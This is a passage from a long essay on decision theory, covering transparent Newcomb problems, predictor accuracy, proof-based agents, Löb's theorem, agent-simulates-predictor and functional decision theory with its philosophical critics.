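| Both boxes | One box | "empty" | $0 | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | "empty" | $1,000 | $11,000 |

If the predictor is infallible, no policy pays $1,001,000, because an agent that would take both boxes on "full" only ever meets an empty box. An agent looking at a full box may still reason that it can have either that sum or $1,000,000. In the notation of the general formula, P("full" | f) is 1 for the first two policies and 0 for the last two. One-boxing on "full" is better whichever output the agent gives on "empty", so an agent can find this choice without comparing whole policies the way UDT1.1 does.

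Barnett argues in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, an Oxford philosophy thesis, that somebody standing in front of two boxes can choose a policy. He is answering the objection that she already has a policy and is only picking an act. A policy, he replies, is a collection of pairs, each joining a decision problem to an act, so anyone free to choose the act in one problem is also free to choose between the policies that contain that pair and the policies that don't. In the table, choosing an output for "full" means choosing between the top two rows and the bottom two. Barnett concedes that a causal theorist can accept this and still deny that the effects of a different policy have any bearing on what to do now.

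Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one-boxing on "full" is precisely equivalent to paying the driver. The payoffs match if we add $1,000 to each of the hitchhiker's outcomes. A rescued hitchhiker who pays then has $1,000,000, one who refuses has $1,001,000, and an abandoned one has $1,000. The same three sums are possible for an agent that takes both boxes whenever the big one is empty. Yet the most common view among philosophers is that one should take both transparent boxes, and some who hold it also think that one should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of how they are described. The description of the boxes emphasizes money in plain sight, while the hitchhiker's story emphasizes death in the desert, and refusing the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

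That last difference may be substantive, however, because a debt to one's rescuer is a reason to pay that has nothing to do with prediction, and nobody owes the predictor anything. A person who would pay the driver out of gratitude can consistently take both boxes. The equivalence challenges only someone who thinks self-interest alone justifies paying the driver.

### How accurate the predictor has to be

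Let p be the probability that the forecast is right, whatever the agent's policy. An agent that takes both boxes on "empty" then averages:

One box on "full": p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Both boxes on "full": (1 − p) × $1,001,000 + p × $1,000

One-boxing is better when p × $999,000 exceeds (1 − p) × $1,000,000, or equivalently when p exceeds 1,000,000 / 1,999,000, about 0.50025. At p = 0.99, one-boxing averages $990,010 and two-boxing averages $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures. For a large prize H and a small prize L, the threshold is H / (2H − L). If the big box held only $10,000, the predictor would have to be right more than about 53% of the time for one-boxing to be better.

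The threshold was 0.5005 in the opaque version, so transparency brings it closer to one half. In the opaque version, a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not the other box holds anything. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) points out that in the transparent version the predictor forecasts only how the agent responds to two full boxes, so a misjudged agent sees the empty box and can take the $1,000 without penalty.

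Allowing the predictor some error keeps EDT's expected value for taking both boxes defined. EDT calculates that value by conditioning on the agent seeing a full box and taking both, an event with probability zero if the predictor is infallible. With any small chance of error, an EDT agent compares $1,001,000 for both boxes with $1,000,000 for one, and takes both.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent following EDT would pay for a blindfold. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and its forecast accounts for whether the agent will be blindfolded. A blindfolded EDT agent faces the opaque problem, takes one box and averages $990,000. If it can see the boxes, it takes both and averages $11,000, so before the forecast it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because it takes both boxes either way. An updateless agent would pay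 up to $10 to see the boxes, since it could then take the $1,000 on the rare occasions when the predictor wrongly leaves the big box empty.

A single figure for accuracy can mislead, though. Let a be the probability that the predictor fills the box for an agent that would take one box on "full", and b the probability for an agent that would take both. Their average payoffs are $1,000 + a × $999,000 and $1,000 + b × $1,000,000 respectively. One-boxing is therefore better exactly when b is less than 0.999a, meaning that would-be two-boxers find the box full more than 0.1% less often than would-be one-boxers.

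It is hard to tell from a track record whether the predictor can forecast what players would do. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* describes a record in which everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some people who saw an empty box were indignant, but according to the article they were probably wrong about what they would have done. However, if the predictor filled the box at random for half the players, and every player so far would have taken one box, the record would look the same and the indignant players would be right. Such a record is informative only if some of the players would have taken both boxes. When the player is a program that others can copy, they can check the forecast directly by running the copy on the input "full".

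The error rate above which paying becomes the better policy also depends on the stakes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of counterfactual blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens a loss of $1,000,000, and sometimes misjudges the agent. An agent with a policy of paying loses $1,000 every time. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. At 0.0011, refusing costs $1,100, and the agent should pay. Refusing is therefore better only if she is wrong less than once in a thousand times. When she is wrong, the refuser loses $1,000,000 knowing that paying $1,000 would have prevented it.

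### Simulation, inference and statistics

The line Predict(S, "full") can stand for several ways of making a forecast, and they differ in whether anyone runs S on "full".

If the predictor simulates the agent, it runs S on the input "full", so S receives that input at least once whatever its policy is. If S returns "one box", the predictor fills the big box and the real agent runs S on "full" again. If S returns "both boxes", the predictor leaves the big box empty and the real agent runs S only on "empty".

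A predictor can also work out the answer without running S. It may read the source code and notice that the last line returns "both boxes" whatever comes before it. It then leaves the box empty, and S never runs on "full". If S instead takes one box on "full", it still runs on that input once, in front of the real box.

| | Output on "full" is one box | Output on "full" is both boxes |
|---|---|---|
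| Predictor simulates | Two runs on "full", one of them real | One simulated run on "full", one real run on "empty" |
| Predictor infers | One real run on "full" | No run on "full", one real run on "empty" |

In the lower right-hand cell, the predictor can be right about what the function would return even though nobody calls it, because the value that a program assigns to an input is a fact about the program. Similarly, the sum of 6,288 and 1,048 is 7,336 even if nobody ever adds them, and somebody can prove that the sum is even without calculating it. In the same way, a predictor may prove that S gives the same output on two inputs without knowing what that output is.

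Yudkowsky and Soares use arithmetic to explain why the predictor's method makes no difference to the best policy. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will show the same answer to the same sum, even if they differ in design and have no causal contact. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depend* on it. In their account, the predictor can represent the agent with a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a simulation. An imperfect representation weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it.

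The predictor does not have to reproduce the whole person either. The essay *notes on can you control the past* imagines Omicron, Omega's little sister, who cannot predict what you will draw but can easily predict whether you will take one box. Your decision procedure may have run on a simple problem in the past even though nobody there had your memories. What counts as the same input therefore depends on how the agent decides. Strictly, an input includes everything the agent remembers, and a simulation would have to supply all of it. But if the agent first reduces the situation to an abstract problem and ignores the rest, the predictor only has to supply that problem. An agent whose answer also depends on irrelevant details, such as what it ate for breakfast, is harder to predict and will find the box full less reliably.

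A predictor that relies on statistics may fill the box regardless of the agent's own policy. Suppose it has found that 90% of left-handed people take one box when they see "full" and 90% of right-handed people take both. It fills the box for left-handers only, and it is right nine times out of ten. A left-handed agent will find the box full whatever her policy is, so for her both a and b are 1, and the best policy is to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general point with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the Tokyo one's colour. Barnett likewise distinguishes predictors, whose forecasts respond to the agent's decision procedure, from a brain lesion that happens to be common among people who choose a certain way.

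*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes an experiment in which a single number gives the strength of the link. A learning agent faces the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, and its policy is a probability r of taking one box. A predictor of accuracy α reads the policy and forecasts one box with probability

(2α − 1) × r + (1 − α)

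At α = 1 this equals r, and at α = 0.5 it is one half for every policy. The factor 2α − 1 is how much the forecast shifts when the agent goes from never taking one box to always taking it. The agent in the experiment consistently settled on the optimal policy. For the left-handed agent the corresponding factor is zero, even though forecasts about people in general are 90% accurate.

Statistics can still depend on an agent's policy if the people in the sample were running the same algorithm, because the algorithm's output on "full" then produced those statistics. An agent may not know how closely it resembles the people in the sample, or which method the predictor uses. Neal, for example, says only that the predictor examines the participant and perhaps knows some of their history, so the predictor could be using a simulation. The agent would then also have to consider how likely it is to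 be in that simulation.

### What an agent can conclude from its input

An agent working out its response to "full" cannot infer that a full box is in front of it. If the predictor simulates the agent and the agent's response to "full" is "both boxes", the only run that receives "full" is the simulation. The agent in that run sees a million dollars, reasons that its choice cannot make the money disappear, and answers "both boxes". The predictor then leaves the box empty.

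With an infallible predictor, the agent can conclude that the real agent sees a full box if its answer to "full" is "one box", and doesn't if its answer is "both boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent reason that its present thoughts are the procedure it runs on seeing a full box, and that the predictor is predicting this procedure while its own body is "(maybe)" carrying it out. The agent asks which inputs would occur, and with what payoffs, for each answer the procedure could give, rather than lowering its probability for a full box and acting on the lower figure.

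Nesov calls a situation impossible if it does not happen, or happens only with very low probability, under the policy the agent actually follows. Predictors may examine a policy's outputs for impossible inputs too. The choice of policy affects which inputs occur, so the set of impossible situations is not fixed before the agent chooses. A thought experiment that begins "you see two full boxes" may therefore describe a situation that the reader's own answer rules out. Nesov argues that the question still makes sense because it is about what the reader's algorithm returns for that input.

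In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a program called tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Suppose someone gives it a record of a hundred rounds in which it always defected and its opponent always cooperated. It will cooperate in the next round. But the record must be false, because tit for tat never defects against an opponent that has always cooperated. The program's policy therefore includes a response to a history that the same policy prevents.

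Opponents of this view find the vocabulary perverse. They say that whatever is happening to them is real, and that if the sky turned green they would act as though it had. They also reasonably ask why an agent should trust a story about a predictor more than its own eyes. One of them accepted that a sufficiently strange situation should make an agent suspect that something it has been told is false, but thought the agent should first doubt the claim of near-perfect prediction. This is a sound objection to staking a great deal on the claim after merely hearing it. But it is an objection to the premises of the puzzle, and someone who rejects those premises faces a different decision problem.

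The two sides also read the puzzle differently. One side takes the full box as given and asks what to do. If the predictor is infallible, that leaves nothing to decide, because only one-boxers can see a full box. If it is right 99% of the time, 99% of the one-boxers and 1% of the two-boxers see one, and within that group every two-boxer is $1,000 richer than every one-boxer. If we count everyone the predictor examined, and assume that they all take both boxes when they see an empty one, the one-boxers are $979,010 richer on average. Both comparisons are correct, but the first leaves out nearly all the two-boxers, because their policy kept them from seeing a full box. The causal theorist regards that as irrelevant to anyone who does see one. The disagreement is sharpest in cases like Bomb, where the agent's input shows that the predictor has almost certainly made a mistake.

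### When the forecast must match what the agent actually sees

In the problem so far, the predictor forecasts the agent's response to "full" even when it then leaves the box empty. People often say, more loosely, that the predictor fills the big box only if the agent will take one box. This causes no problem when the boxes are opaque, because the agent sees the same thing whether or not the big box is full. With transparent boxes it is circular, because the filling determines the input, the input determines the choice, and the choice is supposed to determine the filling.

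The agent's policy determines which fillings make the predictor's forecast correct. If the agent always takes one box, the forecast is correct only when the box is full, and if it always takes both, only when the box is empty. If it takes one box on "full" and both on "empty", either filling makes the forecast correct. If it takes both on "full" and one on "empty", neither does, because the agent always does the opposite of what was predicted. Arbital's article notes this last case and concludes that no predictor could follow the rule for every possible agent.

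For these two policies the expected utility is undefined, because P(x | f) is. Anyone who tries to write the loose rule as a world program will run into the difficulty at once, since the first line would need the value of an input that a later line sets. The author of the puzzle has to say which response the predictor examines, and the best policy depends on the answer. With an infallible predictor the payoffs are:

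| Policy ("full" / "empty") | Fills if one box on "full" | Fills if one box on "empty" | Fills if one box on both | Fills if one box on what the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One / one | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One / both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both / one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | No consistent filling |
| Both / both | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

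If the predictor examines only the response to "empty", the best policy is to take both boxes when the big one is full and to leave the $1,000 behind when the big one is empty. An agent with this policy gets $1,001,000. It never sees an empty box, because the predictor fills the box for an agent that would respond to an empty one by leaving with nothing. Updateless reasoning therefore doesn't always favour one-boxing on "full", and an agent that doesn't know which response the predictor examines has to weigh the possibilities using its prior.

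A puzzle can also include a default rule. For example, the predictor might leave the box empty for anyone whose choice it cannot match with a prediction. The contrary agent then sees an empty box, takes only that box, and gets nothing. The driver in the hitchhiker puzzle needs no such rule, because the people she leaves behind never have to decide whether to pay.

### Fair problems

Some problems leave the agent with no good policy because they reward something other than behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to people she believes follow EDT. A world program for this case would inspect the source code of S instead of using S's output, so two algorithms with the same policy could receive different payoffs. An updateless agent would find that none of its policies could earn the money.

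Causal theorists have long said that Newcomb's problem punishes agents for being rational. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some problems are unfair in this way. They imagine a predictor that rewards exactly the agents that decide by picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor, even if it scans an agent's brain to make the forecast, rewards anyone who will predictably take one box, for whatever reason. They informally call a problem *fair* if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

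Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines a fair problem differently for UDT and for timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier theory of Yudkowsky's that also treats the choice as the output of an algorithm. For UDT, a problem is fair if the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any input, whether or not the agent receives it. For the version of TDT that updates on its observations first, the payoff must depend only on behaviour given the inputs the agent actually receives. The opaque Newcomb problem is fair under both definitions because it has only one input. Transparent boxes and the hitchhiker are fair only under UDT's, since a two-boxer's payoff depends on its output for "full" and a refuser's on his output for "safe in the city", which are inputs they never receive.

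The broader test counts some strange problems as fair. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They consider this unfair because it uses one problem to punish good behaviour in another. By Arbital's definition it is fair to UDT, since the payoff depends on the algorithm's output for some input. An updateless agent that considered such a mind reader slightly more likely than Newcomb's predictor would take both boxes, just as one that expected to meet No-mega often enough would refuse to pay Omega.

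Yudkowsky and Soares say they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. How much this proves depends on who defines fairness. A causal theorist could call a problem fair only if the payoff depends on what the agent's act brings about, which would make Newcomb's problem unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that agents control what they output, even if they don't choose which procedure they implement, and this would restart the original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

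Yudkowsky and Soares point out a gap in even the informal definition. Suppose someone has a copy of an agent that follows FDT, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This problem meets the definition, because the payoff depends only on behaviour. An agent that follows CDT can avoid punishment by acting differently from the copy, but the FDT agent can't, because any change in its output changes the copy's output too. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the right comparison would set the CDT agent against a copy of itself, but they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

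## 2010 to 2015: agents that reason about their own code and simulate their predictors

### Proofs in place of intuition

In his August 2010 LessWrong post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev proposed using formal proofs to fill the gap Dai had left in the mathematical intuition.

Slepnev's model consists of two deterministic programs. The program agent() returns a number that stands for an action, and the program world() calls agent() and returns a utility. The agent can read the source code of both, so it is uncertain only about what it has not yet computed. In Newcomb's problem, let 1 mean taking one box and 2 taking both:

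```
world():
    small_box = 1000
    if agent() = 2: big_box = 0
    else:           big_box = 1000000
    if agent() = 2: return big_box + small_box
    else:           return big_box
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction and the second is the choice. The agent decides as follows:

1. It goes through every proof up to some maximum length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
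2. It notes each theorem of the form "agent() = A implies world() = U".
3. It returns the action A from the theorem with the largest U.

Two such theorems are easy to prove: "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1,000,000" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 1,000". Both follow from the world program, whatever code agent() contains. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So if agent() returns 1, then "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5" is true, and it would be true with any other number in place of 5. The agent needs some protection against acting on statements like these.

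A reader of Slepnev's post explained why the protection works. Suppose the agent could prove two different utilities for an action that it does not take. Taking the action would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, so the agent could also prove that this action yields more utility than any other. It would then take the action, which contradicts the assumption that it does not. So if the proof system is consistent and the search is long enough, the agent finds only the two easy theorems.

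The agent cannot use this argument to predict its own choice. It would have to prove that its own proof system is consistent, which a consistent system of this kind cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The agent can compare its options because it does not know what it will do.

Another reader asked why the agent doesn't replace agent() with each number in turn and run the world program. Slepnev conceded that this works equally well when every call is written explicitly as agent(). But suppose the predictor uses a differently written program, agent2(), which always returns the same number as agent(). If we substitute 2 only for agent(), the prediction stays the same and the calculation favors taking both boxes by $1,000, as it does for CDT. A proof search can prove that the two programs return the same number, and it then finds the same two theorems as before.

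### The choice between $5 and $10

An agent that searches for proofs in a slightly different way can fail at a trivial problem. It can take either $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. If it proves that it will take the $5, then "I take the $10" is provably false, so the agent can prove that taking the $10 would yield nothing, and also that it would yield a million.

The agent can go wrong even if it doesn't begin with a proof of its own choice. Suppose it takes the $10 unless it can prove a statement of the form "taking $5 yields x, and taking $10 yields y" where x is larger than y. Let Q be the statement "taking $5 yields $5, and taking $10 yields $0".

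1. If the agent finds a proof of Q, it takes the $5.
2. It then receives $5, so the first half of Q is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half is true as well.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so PA proves "if Q is provable, then Q is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever PA proves this about a statement, PA also proves the statement.
5. Q is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

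The agent made its choice because of Q, and the choice made Q true, so the agent believed nothing false. *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Nesov, 2012) describes the same failure in Newcomb's problem. An agent might happen to prove very early that one box yields $0 and that two boxes yield $1,000. It would then take both boxes, and both statements would be true.

Probabilities can fail in the same way. One commenter on Slepnev's post considered a world where the agent gets 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning 2. Suppose the mathematical intuition assigns 99% probability to both "agent() = 1 implies world() = 1" and "agent() = 2 implies world() = 5". The agent then returns 2 and gets 5, and both statements are true. A designer therefore cannot show that a mathematical intuition is reliable just by checking that the statements it rates as probable are true.

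### Acting against any proof of one's own action

Nesov's remedy borrows from the proof that no program can determine for every program whether it halts. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that used it to predict whether the second program would halt, and then did the opposite. Nesov's agent similarly acts against its own proof system. Before it compares utilities, it checks for each action whether the system proves that the agent will *not* take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. LessWrong users also call this "playing chicken with the universe".

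If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, the agent never has to carry out the threat. A proof that it will not take the $10 would make it take the $10, so its conclusion would be false, and a sound system contains no such proof. The system cannot prove Q either, because Q and the easy theorem that taking $10 yields $10 together imply that the agent does not take the $10. The agent therefore has only the easy theorems to act on, and it takes the $10.

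The complete check requires a provability oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a statement has any proof. Nesov also gives a version that a real program could run. Suppose the easy theorems have proofs of length at most L. If a misleading theorem such as "taking $10 yields $0" also had a proof that short, combining it with the proof of the easy theorem would give a proof, only slightly longer than 2L, that the agent won't take the $10. An agent that first checks all proofs up to this combined length therefore cannot find the misleading theorem in time to act on it. A reader objected that a longer check changes the agent's code and so might lengthen the easy proofs too. Nesov accepted that the method needs a value of L that holds however long the check is.

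The diagonal method only prevents the agent from proving unconditionally what it will do. In a prisoner's dilemma between copies, the agent may still be able to prove "if I cooperate, the other cooperates", and it needs that theorem to recognize the benefit of cooperating.

### Agent simulates predictor

Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011) describes a problem in which an agent does worse because it knows too much about someone else. Drescher had proposed it in April 2010 under the name "agent simulates predictor". It is Newcomb's problem with an agent that has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor lacks the computing power to run the agent, but it knows the agent's decision theory and roughly how much the agent can compute.

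The agent simulates the predictor and learns its forecast, which is then fixed whether the agent takes one box or two. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without running anything, because it knows that the agent will simulate it and how such an agent uses the result. It therefore leaves the big box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to compute the forecast, but able to see that the forecast depends on its choice, could have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

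*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post with a note dated May 2015, works through two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. They use PA and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that PA is sound. In both versions, the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box.

In the version where the agent succeeds, the predictor can search all the proofs in PA, while the agent has a limited search but reasons in ZFC. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. If PA proves that the agent takes one box, then it does, because PA is sound. If the agent takes one box, then PA can prove this by tracing the agent's finite run step by step. So the agent can prove that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and it takes one box.

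The agent does badly when the two kinds of reasoning are swapped, so that the predictor has the limited search and the stronger axioms, and the agent can search all of PA. The agent can then trace the predictor's run in PA and prove what the forecast is. If the forecast is one box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If the forecast is both boxes, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can quickly prove in ZFC that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves out the $1,000,000.

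A commenter on the post pointed out that the agent in the bad version cannot prove that the predictor's reasoning is consistent, so the agent is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box yields $0 but not that it yields $1,000,000.

Since the predictor here never runs the agent's algorithm, the agent is certain that it is not in the predictor's simulation. Instead, the agent runs the predictor, and this costs it the million. Under UDT, an agent does not revise its probabilities after an *observation*, but this agent calculates the forecast, and nothing in UDT1.1 stops it from using the result. Later work on logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, took up this gap.

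The same reversal of advantage occurs in bargaining. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game they credit to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a very good predictor and writes 9, confident that it will foresee this. The agent does, and writes 1, because any larger number would get it nothing.

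One reader thought Drescher's problem contradicted itself, because the predictor takes the agent's two-boxing into account while the agent treats the forecast as unaffected by its choice. But both parts correctly describe what the two programs do, and the problem exposes the mismatch between them. Another reader complained that the predictor has an unfair advantage, since in Slepnev's formal version it can assume that the agent's reasoning is consistent, while the agent can't assume the same of the predictor. If both made the assumption, both systems would be inconsistent.

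Chris Leong, in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, points out that the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for it. Two agents that would both take one box could receive different amounts if the predictor can follow the reasoning of only one of them. This is unfair by the informal standard that only behaviour should count. Leong instead asks whether a problem captures some aspect of a real one, and he believes Drescher distilled this one from bargaining. His test seems better here, since people do negotiate with others whose reasoning they can only partly follow.

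An obvious response is to have the agent decide before it computes the forecast. Nesov sketched a way to do this with the diagonal method. The predictor tries to prove that the agent takes one box, and otherwise forecasts two. The agent commits to taking both boxes if it proves outright, within a fixed small number of steps, that the forecast is one box. This prevents it from deriving the forecast early in its reasoning, but it can still prove "if I take one box, the forecast is one box". It acts on that theorem and stops, long before a full simulation would finish. The predictor might then be able to follow the agent's short line of reasoning and fill the box.

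Nesov listed proving that this works as one of the open problems. Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting, and Nesov replied that he was not proposing a complete decision procedure. An agent would need a general rule for when to stop thinking, and would have to apply it before learning what further thought would reveal.

### Two programs that run each other

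If the weak predictor tried to run the agent, neither would ever finish. The agent's run would start a run of the predictor, which would start another run of the agent, and so on, with each run waiting for the next to finish. The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that both follow the rule "run the other program and do whatever it does".

One way to ensure that the programs finish is to limit how deeply they can simulate each other. Each program gets a limit, say 100, and passes on one less to the program it runs. A program with a limit of zero returns a default action without running anything. This default determines the outcome. If it is to cooperate, the innermost run cooperates, every run around it copies that answer, and both players cooperate. If it is to defect, both players defect.

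The programs can also read each other's code and search for proofs. One of Slepnev's readers worried that two copies of agent() in a prisoner's dilemma would call each other forever. Slepnev answered that agent() never runs itself. It only checks proofs up to a fixed length, so it always halts. He had earlier written a program that cooperates if it can prove that both players return the same output, and otherwise defects. When two such programs meet, if there is a proof that their outputs are the same, both find it and cooperate, which makes their outputs the same. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both cooperate. This kind of circular reasoning led the agent choosing between $5 and $10 to the worse option, but here it leads to the better one.

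The program succeeds because its rule names cooperation in advance, without comparing utilities. Slepnev doubted that a utility-maximising agent could do as well in general. If the two players' payoffs differ even slightly, each has to predict what the other's search will lead it to do. Proving that an agent will settle on a certain action requires proving that its search won't find a theorem that guarantees a higher payoff, which again requires a proof that the agent's system is consistent.

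A third way to avoid an endless chain of runs is to give every run a small chance of stopping. Suppose each program cooperates immediately with probability 1%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The chain then ends with probability 1. It contains 100 runs on average, and more than 500 only about 0.7% of the time. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so two such programs always cooperate. Against an opponent that always defects, the program defects 99% of the time, so it loses little by occasionally cooperating.

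### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

In the 2015 version of their paper, Soares and Fallenstein call the two halves of UDT *policy selection* and *logical counterfactuals*. A logical counterfactual is an account of what else would be true if an algorithm returned something it does not return. They illustrate the need for logical counterfactuals with a case they call retro blackmail.

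In a variant of counterfactual blackmail, the demand is still $100 million, with $150 million at stake, but the researcher obtained the agent's original source code some time ago, and the agent has since had a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. A CDT agent declines to rewrite itself. It reasons that the rewrite cannot affect what the researcher concludes from the old code, and that if the demand comes, it will be better off paying. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Policy selection alone does not help, because no policy chosen now can causally affect the stolen code.

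Soares and Fallenstein consider two ways to supply the logical counterfactuals. One is to draw a causal graph with an extra node for the agent's algorithm, change the value of that node, and see what follows. This requires finding every place where the algorithm is at work, including versions in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code. The graph also has to show how imperfect copies depend on the algorithm, such as an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

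The other way is a proof search like Slepnev's, applied to policies. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looks for a policy that PA proves will lead to each one, and returns the first it finds. In retro blackmail the outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. Starting with 0, the search finds no proof that paying leads to it, because the researcher blackmails an agent that would pay. It finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the program that the researcher examined would refuse too, so the agent refuses. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are, because the proof identifies them.

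The proof search still fails as a general account of what *would* happen if a program acted differently. For example, a program might simply return "Low" in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that "Med" would yield 3, and the search may select "Med" as the program's best option. The search is safe when it evaluates the agent running it, because a proof that the agent would never choose some policy could make the agent choose it, as in Nesov's method. It therefore produces good recommendations for such an agent without explaining what it means for a program to have done otherwise. It also needs an oracle to report which proofs exist, and it cannot handle chance, where the agent must weigh several possible outcomes of one policy.

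Researchers know how to state one of the two requirements, policy selection, at least for an agent whose possible observations and actions are given. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals existed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz found the same gap in functional decision theory in 2018. Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood about what its algorithm returns, but do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition. MacDermott and colleagues still regarded the problem as unsolved in 2023.

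Schwarz questions whether the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a given option in the problem. This supposition is logically consistent because such agents are possible, though some of them may follow a different decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares do not allow for that possibility, because their agent remains certain under every supposition that it follows functional decision theory.

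## 2017 to 2021: philosophers' objections and cases in which the agent might not exist

### Functional decision theory

Academic philosophers learned of these ideas mainly through functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out in 2017. An agent that follows FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. It asks which output would have the best results, given that a twin or a predictor may be computing the same function.

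The formal version uses a causal graph with an extra node for the agent's algorithm, as Soares and Fallenstein had suggested. A CDT agent sets the node for its physical act to each option in turn and recalculates whatever lies downstream, whereas an FDT agent does this with the node for the output of its decision function. If P is the agent's probability distribution, G its graph and x what it has observed, it returns the output a that maximises

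E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

Here V is the value of the outcome, E is its expectation, and "do" means setting the node to a. In Newcomb's problem the forecast and the act both depend on this node, so they change together. The agent uses the observation x only to determine which node it sets, whereas a CDT agent would also use x to revise its probabilities.

Like UDT1, this formula picks one output for one input, whereas UDT1.1 compares complete policies. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer the policy version, and that the difference doesn't affect the cases in their paper. FDT also takes the graph of logical dependencies as given, while Dai relied on the mathematical intuition to supply those dependencies.

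The graph distinguishes predictors from things that merely correlate with the agent's choice. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, which 1% of other people get. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, EDT abstains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. FDT smokes because the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function, and CDT smokes too. A CDT agent would bind itself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if it could do so before the prediction, but it would not bind itself to abstain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that the two problems differ.

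Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, brought FDT into *The Journal of Philosophy*, three years after MIRI's *New paper* (2017) announced a first version. MIRI points to a case called XOR blackmail as showing where EDT goes wrong. A homeowner may have termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner would pay on receiving the letter. EDT pays, because a payer who gets the letter has no termites. But if termites have probability t, the two policies lose on average:

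Pay: t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Refuse: t × $1,000,000

Paying leaves the number of termites unchanged and brings letters to healthy houses. FDT refuses, and so does CDT.

### Which agent it is good to be

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published objections he first made as a referee for a philosophy journal, which rejected the 2017 paper. He thinks FDT confuses what one should do with what kind of agent it is good to be. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is no longer an option.

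Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But that average includes the effect of an agent's disposition on which problems it meets, so it is the relevant measure for an engineer who wants to build a successful agent. Schwarz would rather compare how agents do in a wide range of problems, however those problems came about. By that test, the CDT agent does better once the demand has arrived or the transparent box is full. He admits that he cannot prove his test is the better one.

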